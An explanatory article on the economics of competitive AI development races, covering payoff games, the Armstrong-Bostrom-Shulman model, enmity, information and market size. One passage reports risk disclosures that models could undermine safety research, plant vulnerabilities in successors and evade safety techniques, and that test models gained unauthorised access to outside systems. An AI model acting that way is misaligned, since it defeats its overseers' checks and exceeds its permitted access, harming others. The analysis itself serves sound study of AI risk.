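# Factors determining whether competitive AI development races end in catastrophe

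## What is an AI development race, and how could one end in catastrophe?

An AI development race is a contest between organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI), in which each benefits from being first or ahead and can move faster by investing less in safety. The contestants are developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Economic models of these races call them teams, firms, labs or players. Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff and time a developer devotes to making a system less likely to cause harm, for example by testing it before release or delaying release until the tests are finished.

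An AI development race may have a finish line or continue indefinitely. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a technological race as one in which several companies pursue the same technology and the first to reach it earns the most. They add that AI may be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and nobody ever wins outright. Formal models cover both cases. In Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the race ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. In Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the race has no finish line, and two firms earn profits until a disaster happens. The difference matters because rivals can reward or punish each other's behaviour when they interact repeatedly, but mostly cannot in a short race.

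A catastrophe is a disaster caused by an AI system that harms everyone, including the winner of the race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets the threshold at 100 million deaths or something morally comparable. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at all cognitive work.) Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh, define catastrophe more narrowly, as an event that wipes out what every developer stood to earn. The developers in their models ignore losses to the rest of humanity, so even the level of safety they would choose jointly may be less than the public would want.

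As of December 2026, commentators count two or three leaders in the United States' AI race. Pejic (2026), in the opinion piece *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominated until recently, with Meta and SpaceX's Grok models well behind. Pejic expects Anthropic and Google to take the lead, because Anthropic can now raise money on the stock market and OpenAI would struggle to. A week earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, had named Anthropic and OpenAI as the two leaders. Their best public models had the same score on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The companies are competing most immediately for revenue, which in the third quarter was $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, by Pejic's figures. Both need it because, by Parekh's count, they have promised to spend about $895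 billion and $750 billion on computing. The larger prize is AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan built around that goal, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

### From a prize to a disaster

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes most of the steps by which a race could end badly. The law requires companies to list risks in such documents, so a listed risk is not a forecast, but the description is still useful because it comes from a leading developer.

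The path from competition to catastrophe starts with the reward for being first. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic acknowledges its success depends in large part on having the best frontier models. Askell and colleagues give general reasons why being early might help a company. Customers find it costly to switch, and the first company can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals. They also concede that latecomers often do better, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Where being first is worth little, competition puts little pressure on safety, and the later steps toward catastrophe become much less likely.

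Next, the prize draws time and computing power away from safety. Gan describes the choice in terms of chips, which can serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, but not all at once. In his illustrative scenario a developer at full speed puts 50% of its computing power into stronger models and 5% into safety, and customers get the remainder. Time is the other cost. Delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. And speed can reduce safety even when nobody touches the safety budget. Gan holds the 5% fixed, and in his scenario a year of safety research at that level cuts the danger of every later, stronger model to about 36% of what it would have been. A developer that reaches those models a year sooner has to do without that year's knowledge. (He fitted the 36% to an assumed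 scenario, so only the direction of the effect should carry over to real developers.)

In the third step, a developer has a system with faults that nobody has found. The public may never see this system, because developers use their own models internally before and after release. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its models write a growing share of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. A model with unintended goals could therefore weaken the work meant to detect those goals, or plant vulnerabilities in the training of its successors. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their faults may decline.

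Finally, the harm spreads beyond the developer. This has already happened on a small scale, with limited damage. Mills reported that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them obtained administrator access and reached an individual's personal information.

Getting from there to a disaster for everyone takes a much more capable system, and the likelihood of such a disaster is disputed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. This is a personal judgment, though a striking one because his company is in the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe routes to catastrophe other than loss of control, including deliberate misuse by whoever controls the most powerful system and a war that one country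 starts to stop another from getting it.

### What AI adds to the economics of patent races

Economists had a theory of the first part of this chain long before anyone applied it to AI. In a patent race, several firms spend money on research and the first to make the invention takes the patent. Fudenberg and Koh trace this work back to Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), who studied how market structure affects the intensity and speed of research. In later models by Fudenberg and co-authors (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987), firms watch each other's progress and respond to it, so a follower may overtake the leader or become discouraged and drop out.

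The loser of a patent race loses its research budget, and society gets the invention sooner. Askell and colleagues count this as a benefit to innovation, with duplicated effort as the drawback. An AI race adds the risk of a disaster that harms all the racers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, research could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, whichever firm is responsible. A firm that speeds up therefore raises its chance of winning, but also the chance that neither firm profits. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

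These models measure the danger with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan's example is a hazard of 1% a month. Over a year this gives a probability of about 11%, slightly below 12% because each month's 1% applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. Over two years the same rate gives about 21%. A developer that takes twice as long is exposed for twice as long, so going slower lowers its total risk only if the slower pace cuts the average monthly hazard by more than half. In Gan's model, delay can raise or lower the risk, since it gives safety knowledge time to build up but also adds months of living with dangerous systems.

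This is why the current debate is more about pacing than about slowness as such. Pacing means letting capabilities advance only as fast as safety work does, rather than racing, which means developing at full speed. The heads of several American developers called for pacing in September 2026.

The shared disaster also creates an externality, a harm that one party imposes on others and therefore leaves out of its own calculation. Suppose three developers would each lose 100 in a catastrophe, and one of them can earn an extra 2 by speeding up, which raises the risk by one percentage point. Speeding up adds 1 to that developer's expected loss, so it is still 1 better off. But each rival also loses 1 in expectation, so the three together are worse off by 1, even without counting the public. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger that the developer ignores.

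### Two games with different endings

Whether developers cut safety depends on what each expects the other to do, and a payoff table is the simplest way to show this. The numbers in the first table come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to present the case for racing. They had countries in mind, but the same logic applies to two companies. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

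| | B invests in safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests in safety** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A cuts safety** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B invests in safety, A gets 3 by also investing and 4 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 0 by investing and 2 by cutting. A therefore does better by cutting whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both cut and get 2, although both would have got 3 by investing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both parties cutting is the only Nash equilibrium in this table. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

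Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that these are the wrong numbers for a race to an AI far beyond human ability. If such a system is powerful enough to be worth racing for, they reason, then losing control of it would be ruinous, and a hurried winner is more likely to lose control. Winning alone is then worth much less than not racing at all:

| | B invests in safety | B cuts safety |
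|---|---|---|
| **A invests in safety** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A cuts safety** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B invests in safety, A now does best by investing too (10 against 2). If B cuts safety, A still does best by cutting it (1 against 0). There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one where both invest and one where both cut. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but each chase a hare if they doubt the others. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) credits Jervis with an earlier analysis of arms competition between states as a stag hunt, in which a state prefers restraint when it expects restraint from others.

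The amount of trust needed for the good outcome depends on the payoffs. With the numbers in the second table, A should invest in safety if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above one in nine. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A should not invest in safety even if it is certain that B will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a case that falls between the two games. They argue that racing is more dangerous and winning less valuable than supporters of racing think, so they lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1 and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking, that is right, because a player whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not. But racing still does better than restraint if the rival races,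 so a player who worries that its rival might race would race too.

Nobody has measured the real payoffs, and people in the debate do not always distinguish between the games. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the companies as seeing a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough to make them slow down, they are in a stag hunt. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, fits either game. Its signers describe intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and ask for tools to pace the whole frontier.

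### When competition rewards safety

In most industries, safety has financial benefits for companies as well as costs. Askell and colleagues start from the standard economic view that buyers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones will pay more for the safe ones, while courts and regulators punish companies that sell unsafe ones. They ask why drug companies, which like AI developers gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear much of the cost of their failures.

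AI shows some sign of this. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its concern for safety, and Pejic puts its share of business spending on direct access to language models at 55%. Its reputation for safety has evidently not driven customers away, but it may not be what attracts them, since Pejic attributes Anthropic's lead to OpenAI's decision to favour consumers over businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which several firms build products on one provider's language model. In the model, competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Frontier developers are in the same position as the provider, which may invest too little because it does not collect the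 full value of its safety work.

These rewards work best for faults that customers notice and can trace. Car buyers care about brakes partly to protect themselves, but a pedestrian has no say in the purchase, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would be in the pedestrian's position. Punishment also comes only after an accident, which is too late if the accident is a catastrophe, and it can fall on the wrong company. Anthropic told investors, as quoted by Ortutay, that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and its own business. This gives a careful developer a reason to want careful rivals, but it also means that a careless developer's rivals share the harm from its accident.

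Insurers could charge developers for the danger in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance against catastrophic risks should be compulsory, because insurers would then enforce minimum safety measures. Without such a requirement, many developers probably see falling behind competitors as a more pressing threat to their survival than catastrophic liability, since that liability is rare and uncertain. The possible loss may also be too large to insure. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted by Nolan, that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

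## Why would a developer cut safety if disaster would hurt it too?

Self-preservation may not be enough to keep developers careful, even though a catastrophe would ruin the developer that caused it along with everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show why. It appeared in a journal in 2016, and several later models of AI races build on it.

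In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. Each also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect these odds, because only the winner's AI is used.

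A disaster is worth 0 to every team. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the same for all teams. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if e = 1.

The number μ describes how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score. If μ is 10, two teams' capabilities typically differ by several points, so the extra point rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by lowering its safety level by little more than 0.1.

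### How a small cut pays

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time and gets an average payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time. Its AI causes a disaster in 10% of those wins, but its average payoff still rises to 0.536. Its rival's average payoff drops to 0.405, which gives the rival a reason to cut safety too.

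The cutting stops when both teams reach s = 0.5. A further cut to 0.4 would give a team 59.5% of 0.4, or 0.238, which is less than the 0.25 it already gets. This is a Nash equilibrium even though each team is half as well off as when both were completely safe, and the chance of disaster is 1/2.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the general result by weighing the same two effects. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n, and one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

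- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es. The expected gain is therefore εes/μ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). If this is more than 1, the teams choose s = 1 and the race is completely safe.

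Self-preservation is a weak restraint on cutting safety because a team's own precautions protect it only when it wins the race. With two teams, each wins half the time, and the rest of the time its fate depends on the winner's precautions. With more teams, each wins less often, so safety falls further.

Safety also rises with μ, and when μ is near zero the teams take almost no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change μ much, since it depends mostly on the technology. Their best suggestion is to steer research toward approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

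### Why knowing more makes the race more dangerous

The case described so far assumes that no team knows anything about capabilities, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard powerful AI would be to build. They also solved the model for two other cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where every team knows everyone's.

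A team that knows only its own capability adjusts its safety to it. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team can win only by taking risks. With two teams, a team of capability x wins when its rival is weaker, which has probability x/μ, so the added risk of disaster from cutting safety by ε lowers its expected payoff by εx/μ. Suppose safety rises in proportion to capability, with s = kx. Strong teams then give up part of their advantage for safety, which makes the scores closer together than the capabilities. A cut of ε therefore adds ε/((1 − k)μ) to the chance of winning, instead of ε/μ. Each extra win is worth ekx. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives k = 1/(1 + e). For n teams, the same steps give a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1.

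When everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking would earn the second team just under s − Δ, while staying behind would earn it (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise its safety until these two payoffs are equal, at s = Δ/e. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

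If the gap is no larger than e, the leader uses its whole advantage for safety, and the two teams finish with practically equal scores even when their capabilities differ. By this reasoning, the equal scores of Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models don't show that the two companies are equally capable or equally careful.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall risk in each case:

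| What teams know | Safety of the winner | Risk of disaster at low μ | Risk of disaster at higher μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n+1)(en − e + 1)), if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n+1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)μⁿ) |

For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, these formulas give a risk of 1/2 with no information, 2/3 when teams know their own capability, and 2/3 when they know everyone's. When teams know only their own capability, the winner's capability averages 2/3 and its safety is half of that, or 1/3, which leaves a risk of 2/3. When they know everyone's, the leader's safety equals the gap between the two teams because e = 1, and that gap also averages 1/3. At μ = 2 the three risks are 0, 1/3 and 5/12. The next table shows these risks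 as percentages and adds the same cases at half the enmity.

| Two teams | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. At e = 1 and μ = 1, each team then chooses a safety level of 0.5. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/2, so it reaches 0.5 only if it is as capable as a team can be. This is partly because scores are closer together, so each cut in safety overtakes twice as many potential rivals. When everything is public, the danger comes from close races. Two teams that know they are almost level will both cut safety deeply, whereas without that knowledge each would have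 allowed for the chance that it was far ahead or far behind.

Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on e and μ. With two teams and e = 1, the two conditions are equally dangerous up to μ = 1, and above that it is safer for teams to know only their own. With e = 0.5, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability until μ reaches 5/3, after which it is safer for them to know only their own.

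Armstrong and colleagues explain that at high μ, when teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner must be a weak team, which can win only if all the others are weak too. The chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. When everything is public, a reckless winner needs only one rival close behind, and the chance of that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ.

Even when enmity is low, a weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability knows the rival may be even weaker, and so even less careful. It cuts safety partly to stop a more reckless team from winning. With two teams and μ = 1, this leaves a disaster risk of about 1/3 even as enmity approaches zero. If capabilities are public, the risk approaches zero as enmity does, because the weaker team can see that the stronger one will win and has little reason to compete with it.

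### What enmity measures

In the model, enmity is what a team loses if a rival succeeds in its place, divided by what it loses in a disaster. It does not measure hatred. Two friendly companies could have an enmity near 1 if the loser would go bankrupt and their managers considered a disaster no worse than bankruptcy. Enmity could be low even between bitter enemies if both expected a disaster to kill everybody.

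If a developer would lose 1 unit of utility from a rival's success and 10 from a disaster, e is 0.1. With two teams and no information about capabilities, the race is then completely safe if μ is at least 0.2. At e = 1, μ would have to be at least 2. A developer's view of how bad a disaster would be may therefore matter as much as its feelings about its rivals.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find something similar in a model of two countries. Each can pause, or race with a 15% risk of disaster, a figure based on surveys of researchers. If the governments think a disaster would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does. When the countries are close in capability and take the danger less seriously, both race.

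Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but if enmity can differ, a leader with no enmity still cuts safety when a rival with high enmity is close behind. The calculation for public information uses only the second team's willingness to take risks, so the e in the leader's safety level, Δ/e, is the second team's enmity. With a gap of 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5 if the second team's enmity is 0.4, but has to come down to 0.2 if that enmity is 1.

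People can change enmity but not μ. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a financial method, in which every firm promises in advance to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. The winner then keeps less, so losing is less bad. Suppose two firms with e = 0.5 and μ = 2 know each other's capabilities and value a donated dollar at 80 cents. By Bova and colleagues' formula, a promise to donate half lowers the effective enmity from 0.5 to about 0.28 and the risk of disaster from 23% to 13%.

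In the same example, the firms would gain by promising to donate everything if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. But the promise would be hard to enforce. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm that had just built the world's most powerful technology might be able to obstruct any court that tried to hold it to its promise.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that most encourages developers to cut safety is that the highest score always wins. The online essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* compares it to a cliff. A team that is just behind gets nothing for its work but can make victory certain by giving up a little safety, and no sensible level of caution would stop it from doing so.

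In reality, a small lead only improves the odds of winning, and the essay derives a rule for this case. If the rival is equally careful, a developer should move resources from safety to speed only if the percentage fall in its chance of a safe outcome, divided by the percentage rise in its chance of winning, is less than its enmity, e. Suppose a cut lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 90% to 81%, a fall of 10%, and raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, a rise of 20%. The ratio is 0.5, so the cut is worthwhile at an enmity of 1 but not at 0.4. If the rival is less careful, the cut is more attractive, because the rival's victory is then more likely to end in disaster.

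Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck into the full model. They add a number m, called decisiveness, for how much a lead counts. At m = 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. At a very large m it always wins, as in the original model. For teams that know at most their own capability, risk rises with m wherever there is any risk at all, and as m approaches zero the teams choose complete safety. (Luck also changes the information result: in their main example, public information is the more dangerous kind only when m is above 6.)

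Their historical illustration is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the British and American governments could see that a bomb was feasible. Spending rose sharply, and the Americans later went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the idea that racing gets worse as success starts to look achievable, but it is weak evidence because the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which also raised enmity.

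AI may also have several winners. One commenter on the essay, who writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, argued that developers do not know who will win and that those who come second can still capture a lot of value. If so, the cliff mostly does not exist, and letting developers know more about each other is probably not a problem. Another commenter replied that the pressure comes from each slightly stronger system bringing in money and power, which developers use to build the next one. This gives them a reason to favour speed hundreds of times over, even without a finish line. That seems a better description of companies that compete for revenue every quarter, and the 2013 model leaves it out.

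Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It counts only the winner's precautions, although a losing developer can also cause a disaster while testing its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that both teams choose less safety when both teams' precautions count, because part of the harm from a team's cut then falls in cases where it has lost the race and has less at stake. With two teams, no information, e = 1 and both teams' precautions counting equally, the safety level is half what it is when only the winner's count. The model also assumes that a team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is. A developer that underestimates the danger would cut safety more than the formulas predict.

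In the model, safety affects a team's progress only by slowing it down. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, objects that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, meaning methods for making an AI do what its developer wants. This is a fair point about much safety work, but developers will do work that improves their product whether or not they are racing, because it pays for itself. The model is about precautions that don't improve the product, such as holding back a finished system for another three months of tests. Rinehart's argument reduces the number of precautions in this group but doesn't show that few remain. The model also assumes that every team will trade these precautions for speed whenever it expects to benefit, which may be wrong for an organisation with firm safety procedures.

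Finally, each team in the model chooses its safety level once, without seeing what the others choose. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same outcome by lowering their safety a little at a time in response to each other, but they do not model this. Their model has a single equilibrium for each state of information, so trust does not affect the outcome. In other models of AI races, mutual racing and mutual pausing can both be stable, as in a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which this happens, and so do Fudenberg and Koh, whose firms can adjust their speed at any moment.

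### Ord's case against a race to the bottom

Teams that would do badly out of a very dangerous race have a reason to leave it. In *AI races*, an unpublished article, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to race to the bottom on safety. According to an AI-generated abstract of the article, a Nash equilibrium with very little safety is unlikely to come about because all parties have better options. They could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

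In the 2013 model, a team does better by leaving a race than by staying in it once the race is dangerous enough. Suppose there are two teams with enmity e = 0.8, μ = 0.2 and no information about capabilities. Each chooses a safety level of 0.125, so the risk of disaster is 87.5% and each team's expected payoff is 0.075. If one team left, the other would have nobody to beat and could be completely safe. The team that left would get 0.2, nearly three times what it gets by racing, without needing any agreement. With two teams, this holds for any enmity below 1, provided μ is low enough.

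At an enmity of exactly 1, a team gains nothing by leaving the race on its own, and drawing lots is a better option. With μ = 0.2, each team's expected payoff is 0.05 from racing and 0.5 from a fair draw whose winner proceeds in complete safety. But the team that loses the draw gets 0 if it keeps its word, so it will want to go back to racing. Sharing safety research avoids this problem because it can make every team's AI safer without changing who is ahead.

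Armstrong and colleagues would not dispute the arithmetic, and they also recommend agreements to move teams off the Nash equilibrium. The dispute is over the assumption that each team chooses its safety level alone and cannot leave the race or make a deal in a way that its rivals can see and rely on. Under that assumption, a team that quietly gives up gains little, because its rival doesn't know it has left and keeps cutting safety to beat it. Ord's conclusion requires an exit or a deal that rivals believe in. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* evidently do not think their companies have such a deal yet.

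The argument also works best for two teams. If one of three teams leaves, the other two keep racing, only a little more safely. In the no-information case at low μ, a team benefits from leaving a three-team race by itself only if enmity is below 0.6.

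## Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

In most models of AI races, adding competitors increases the risk, but in one, the risk is highest with two competitors. The models differ mainly in how often a developer's carelessness harms the developer itself, and in whether that changes as more competitors join.

### From two teams to five

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the effect of extra teams depends on what the teams know and on μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. The table gives the risk of catastrophe at an enmity of 0.5, first for two teams and then for five.

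| What teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 3 | μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% → 60% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Their own | 56% → 72% | 8.3% → 16.7% | 2.1% → 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% → 67% | 15.7% → 33.5% | 8.1% → 18.7% |

When capabilities are public, more teams always add risk, because the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows, and extra teams shrink the average lead. The average gap between first and second falls from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five.

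The exception is the middle row at μ = 6, where five teams are safer than two. A team that knows only its own capability takes full precautions if that capability is at least 1 + e(n − 1), which is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. The strongest team wins, so a catastrophe can happen only if every team's capability is below this threshold.

- At μ = 3, two teams are both below 1.5 a quarter of the time, and the average risk in those cases is 1/3. This gives 8.3%. Five teams are always below 3, with an average risk of 1/6, or 16.7%.
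- At μ = 6, two teams are both below 1.5 one time in 16, which gives 2.1%. Five teams are all below 3 only one time in 32, which gives 0.5%.

Adding teams makes each team less careful, but it also makes it more likely that the winner is strong enough to be careful. At this level of enmity, the second effect is larger when μ is above about 3.8.

This is probably not a good reason to want more developers. Armstrong and colleagues say that splitting up teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot how capable the others were. Today's developers don't see each other's unreleased models, but they can try each other's products and read each other's test results, so their situation seems closer to the bottom row of the table than to the middle one.

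In that row, a dozen developers far behind the leader have no effect, but one nearly level with it removes most of the leader's safety. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading American company has two rivals one month behind it, whereas the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had a single dominant company. Under the 2013 model, those two rivals would make the race much more dangerous, but a fourth company a year behind would make no difference.

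A merger can therefore make the race more dangerous. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 3, 2.8 and 2.5, with enmity still at 0.5. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, or 0.4. If the two followers merge and reach 2.95, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1. A merger between the top two teams would instead raise the leader's safety level, so Armstrong and colleagues' general advice to encourage mergers should depend on which teams are merging.

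### Racing for something with negative value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI is catastrophic. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

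They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though AGI's expected value is negative, whereas firms in smaller markets expect to gain from it. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

A simplified race with invented numbers shows how this can happen, though the paper's own model may differ in its details. A firm gets 1 if it wins with an AI that works and 0 if it loses to a rival whose AI works, and everyone gets −1 if there is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe equals x, the share of the winner's resources that went into speed. Let v be a firm's current expected payoff from the race.

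Winning is worth (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x, which exceeds v, the value to the firm of the race as it stands, by 1 − 2x − v. The firm's chance of winning at any moment is proportional to x, so it chooses the x that maximizes x(1 − 2x − v), which is x = (1 − v)/4. A firm is therefore more careful when v is higher.

Firms also prefer money now to money later, so they give almost no weight to the benefits or harms of AGI that is very far away. The next table shows what happens when resources are so scarce that AGI is very distant and when they are so ample that it is close.

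| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe, scarce resources | Chance of catastrophe, ample resources | Value of the race to each firm, ample resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 25% | 28.6% | −0.14 |

The critical size here is three firms. With five firms and ample resources, each has a 14.3% chance of winning with an AI that works and a 28.6% chance of dying in a catastrophe. All five would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0 to each of them. But a firm that dropped out would get −0.27, which is worse than staying in, because the other four would carry on almost as recklessly as before.

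The same table shows why extra resources per firm help on one side of the cutoff and hurt on the other. More resources bring AGI closer. With two firms, its arrival is good on balance, so a firm that doesn't win today can still expect to benefit later and has less reason to gamble. With five firms, AGI is bad on balance, and winning becomes more urgent as the bad outcome gets nearer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal in their model, even though extra resources make AGI arrive sooner on both sides of the cutoff.

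When there are only a few firms, restricting computing power buys time but can make AGI more dangerous when it comes. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that it might be better to limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. In the table, a single firm with ample resources gives the best result, while a single firm with scarce resources is still in a hurry and is as dangerous as five such firms.

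The paper finds two other policies that can sometimes help. A firm that credibly commits to a slower, safer approach improves its rivals' outlook, so they slow down too, and all can end up better off. A cautious public project can work the same way, since private firms have less to fear from losing to it. But rivals have to believe the commitment. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms in this model decide once and for all, so a firm that broke its word would go unpunished.

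It is unknown whether real developers are above or below the cutoff. The Harris School says the model helps explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. But there are other possible explanations. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose to argue that each chief executive sincerely believes the world would be best off if their own company won, and that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. Someone who believes that would race even if they expected AGI to be good on balance.

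### Why two rivals might be the worst case

Polborn, one of the three co-authors, had reached a different conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Only the player with the loosest restrictions determines whether that point is passed, even if that player would not have won.

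A player that is stricter than the loosest one can loosen its restrictions to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. All players therefore end up equally loose. The player that most wants to win sets that level, because it is the most tempted to loosen its restrictions further and the others have to follow.

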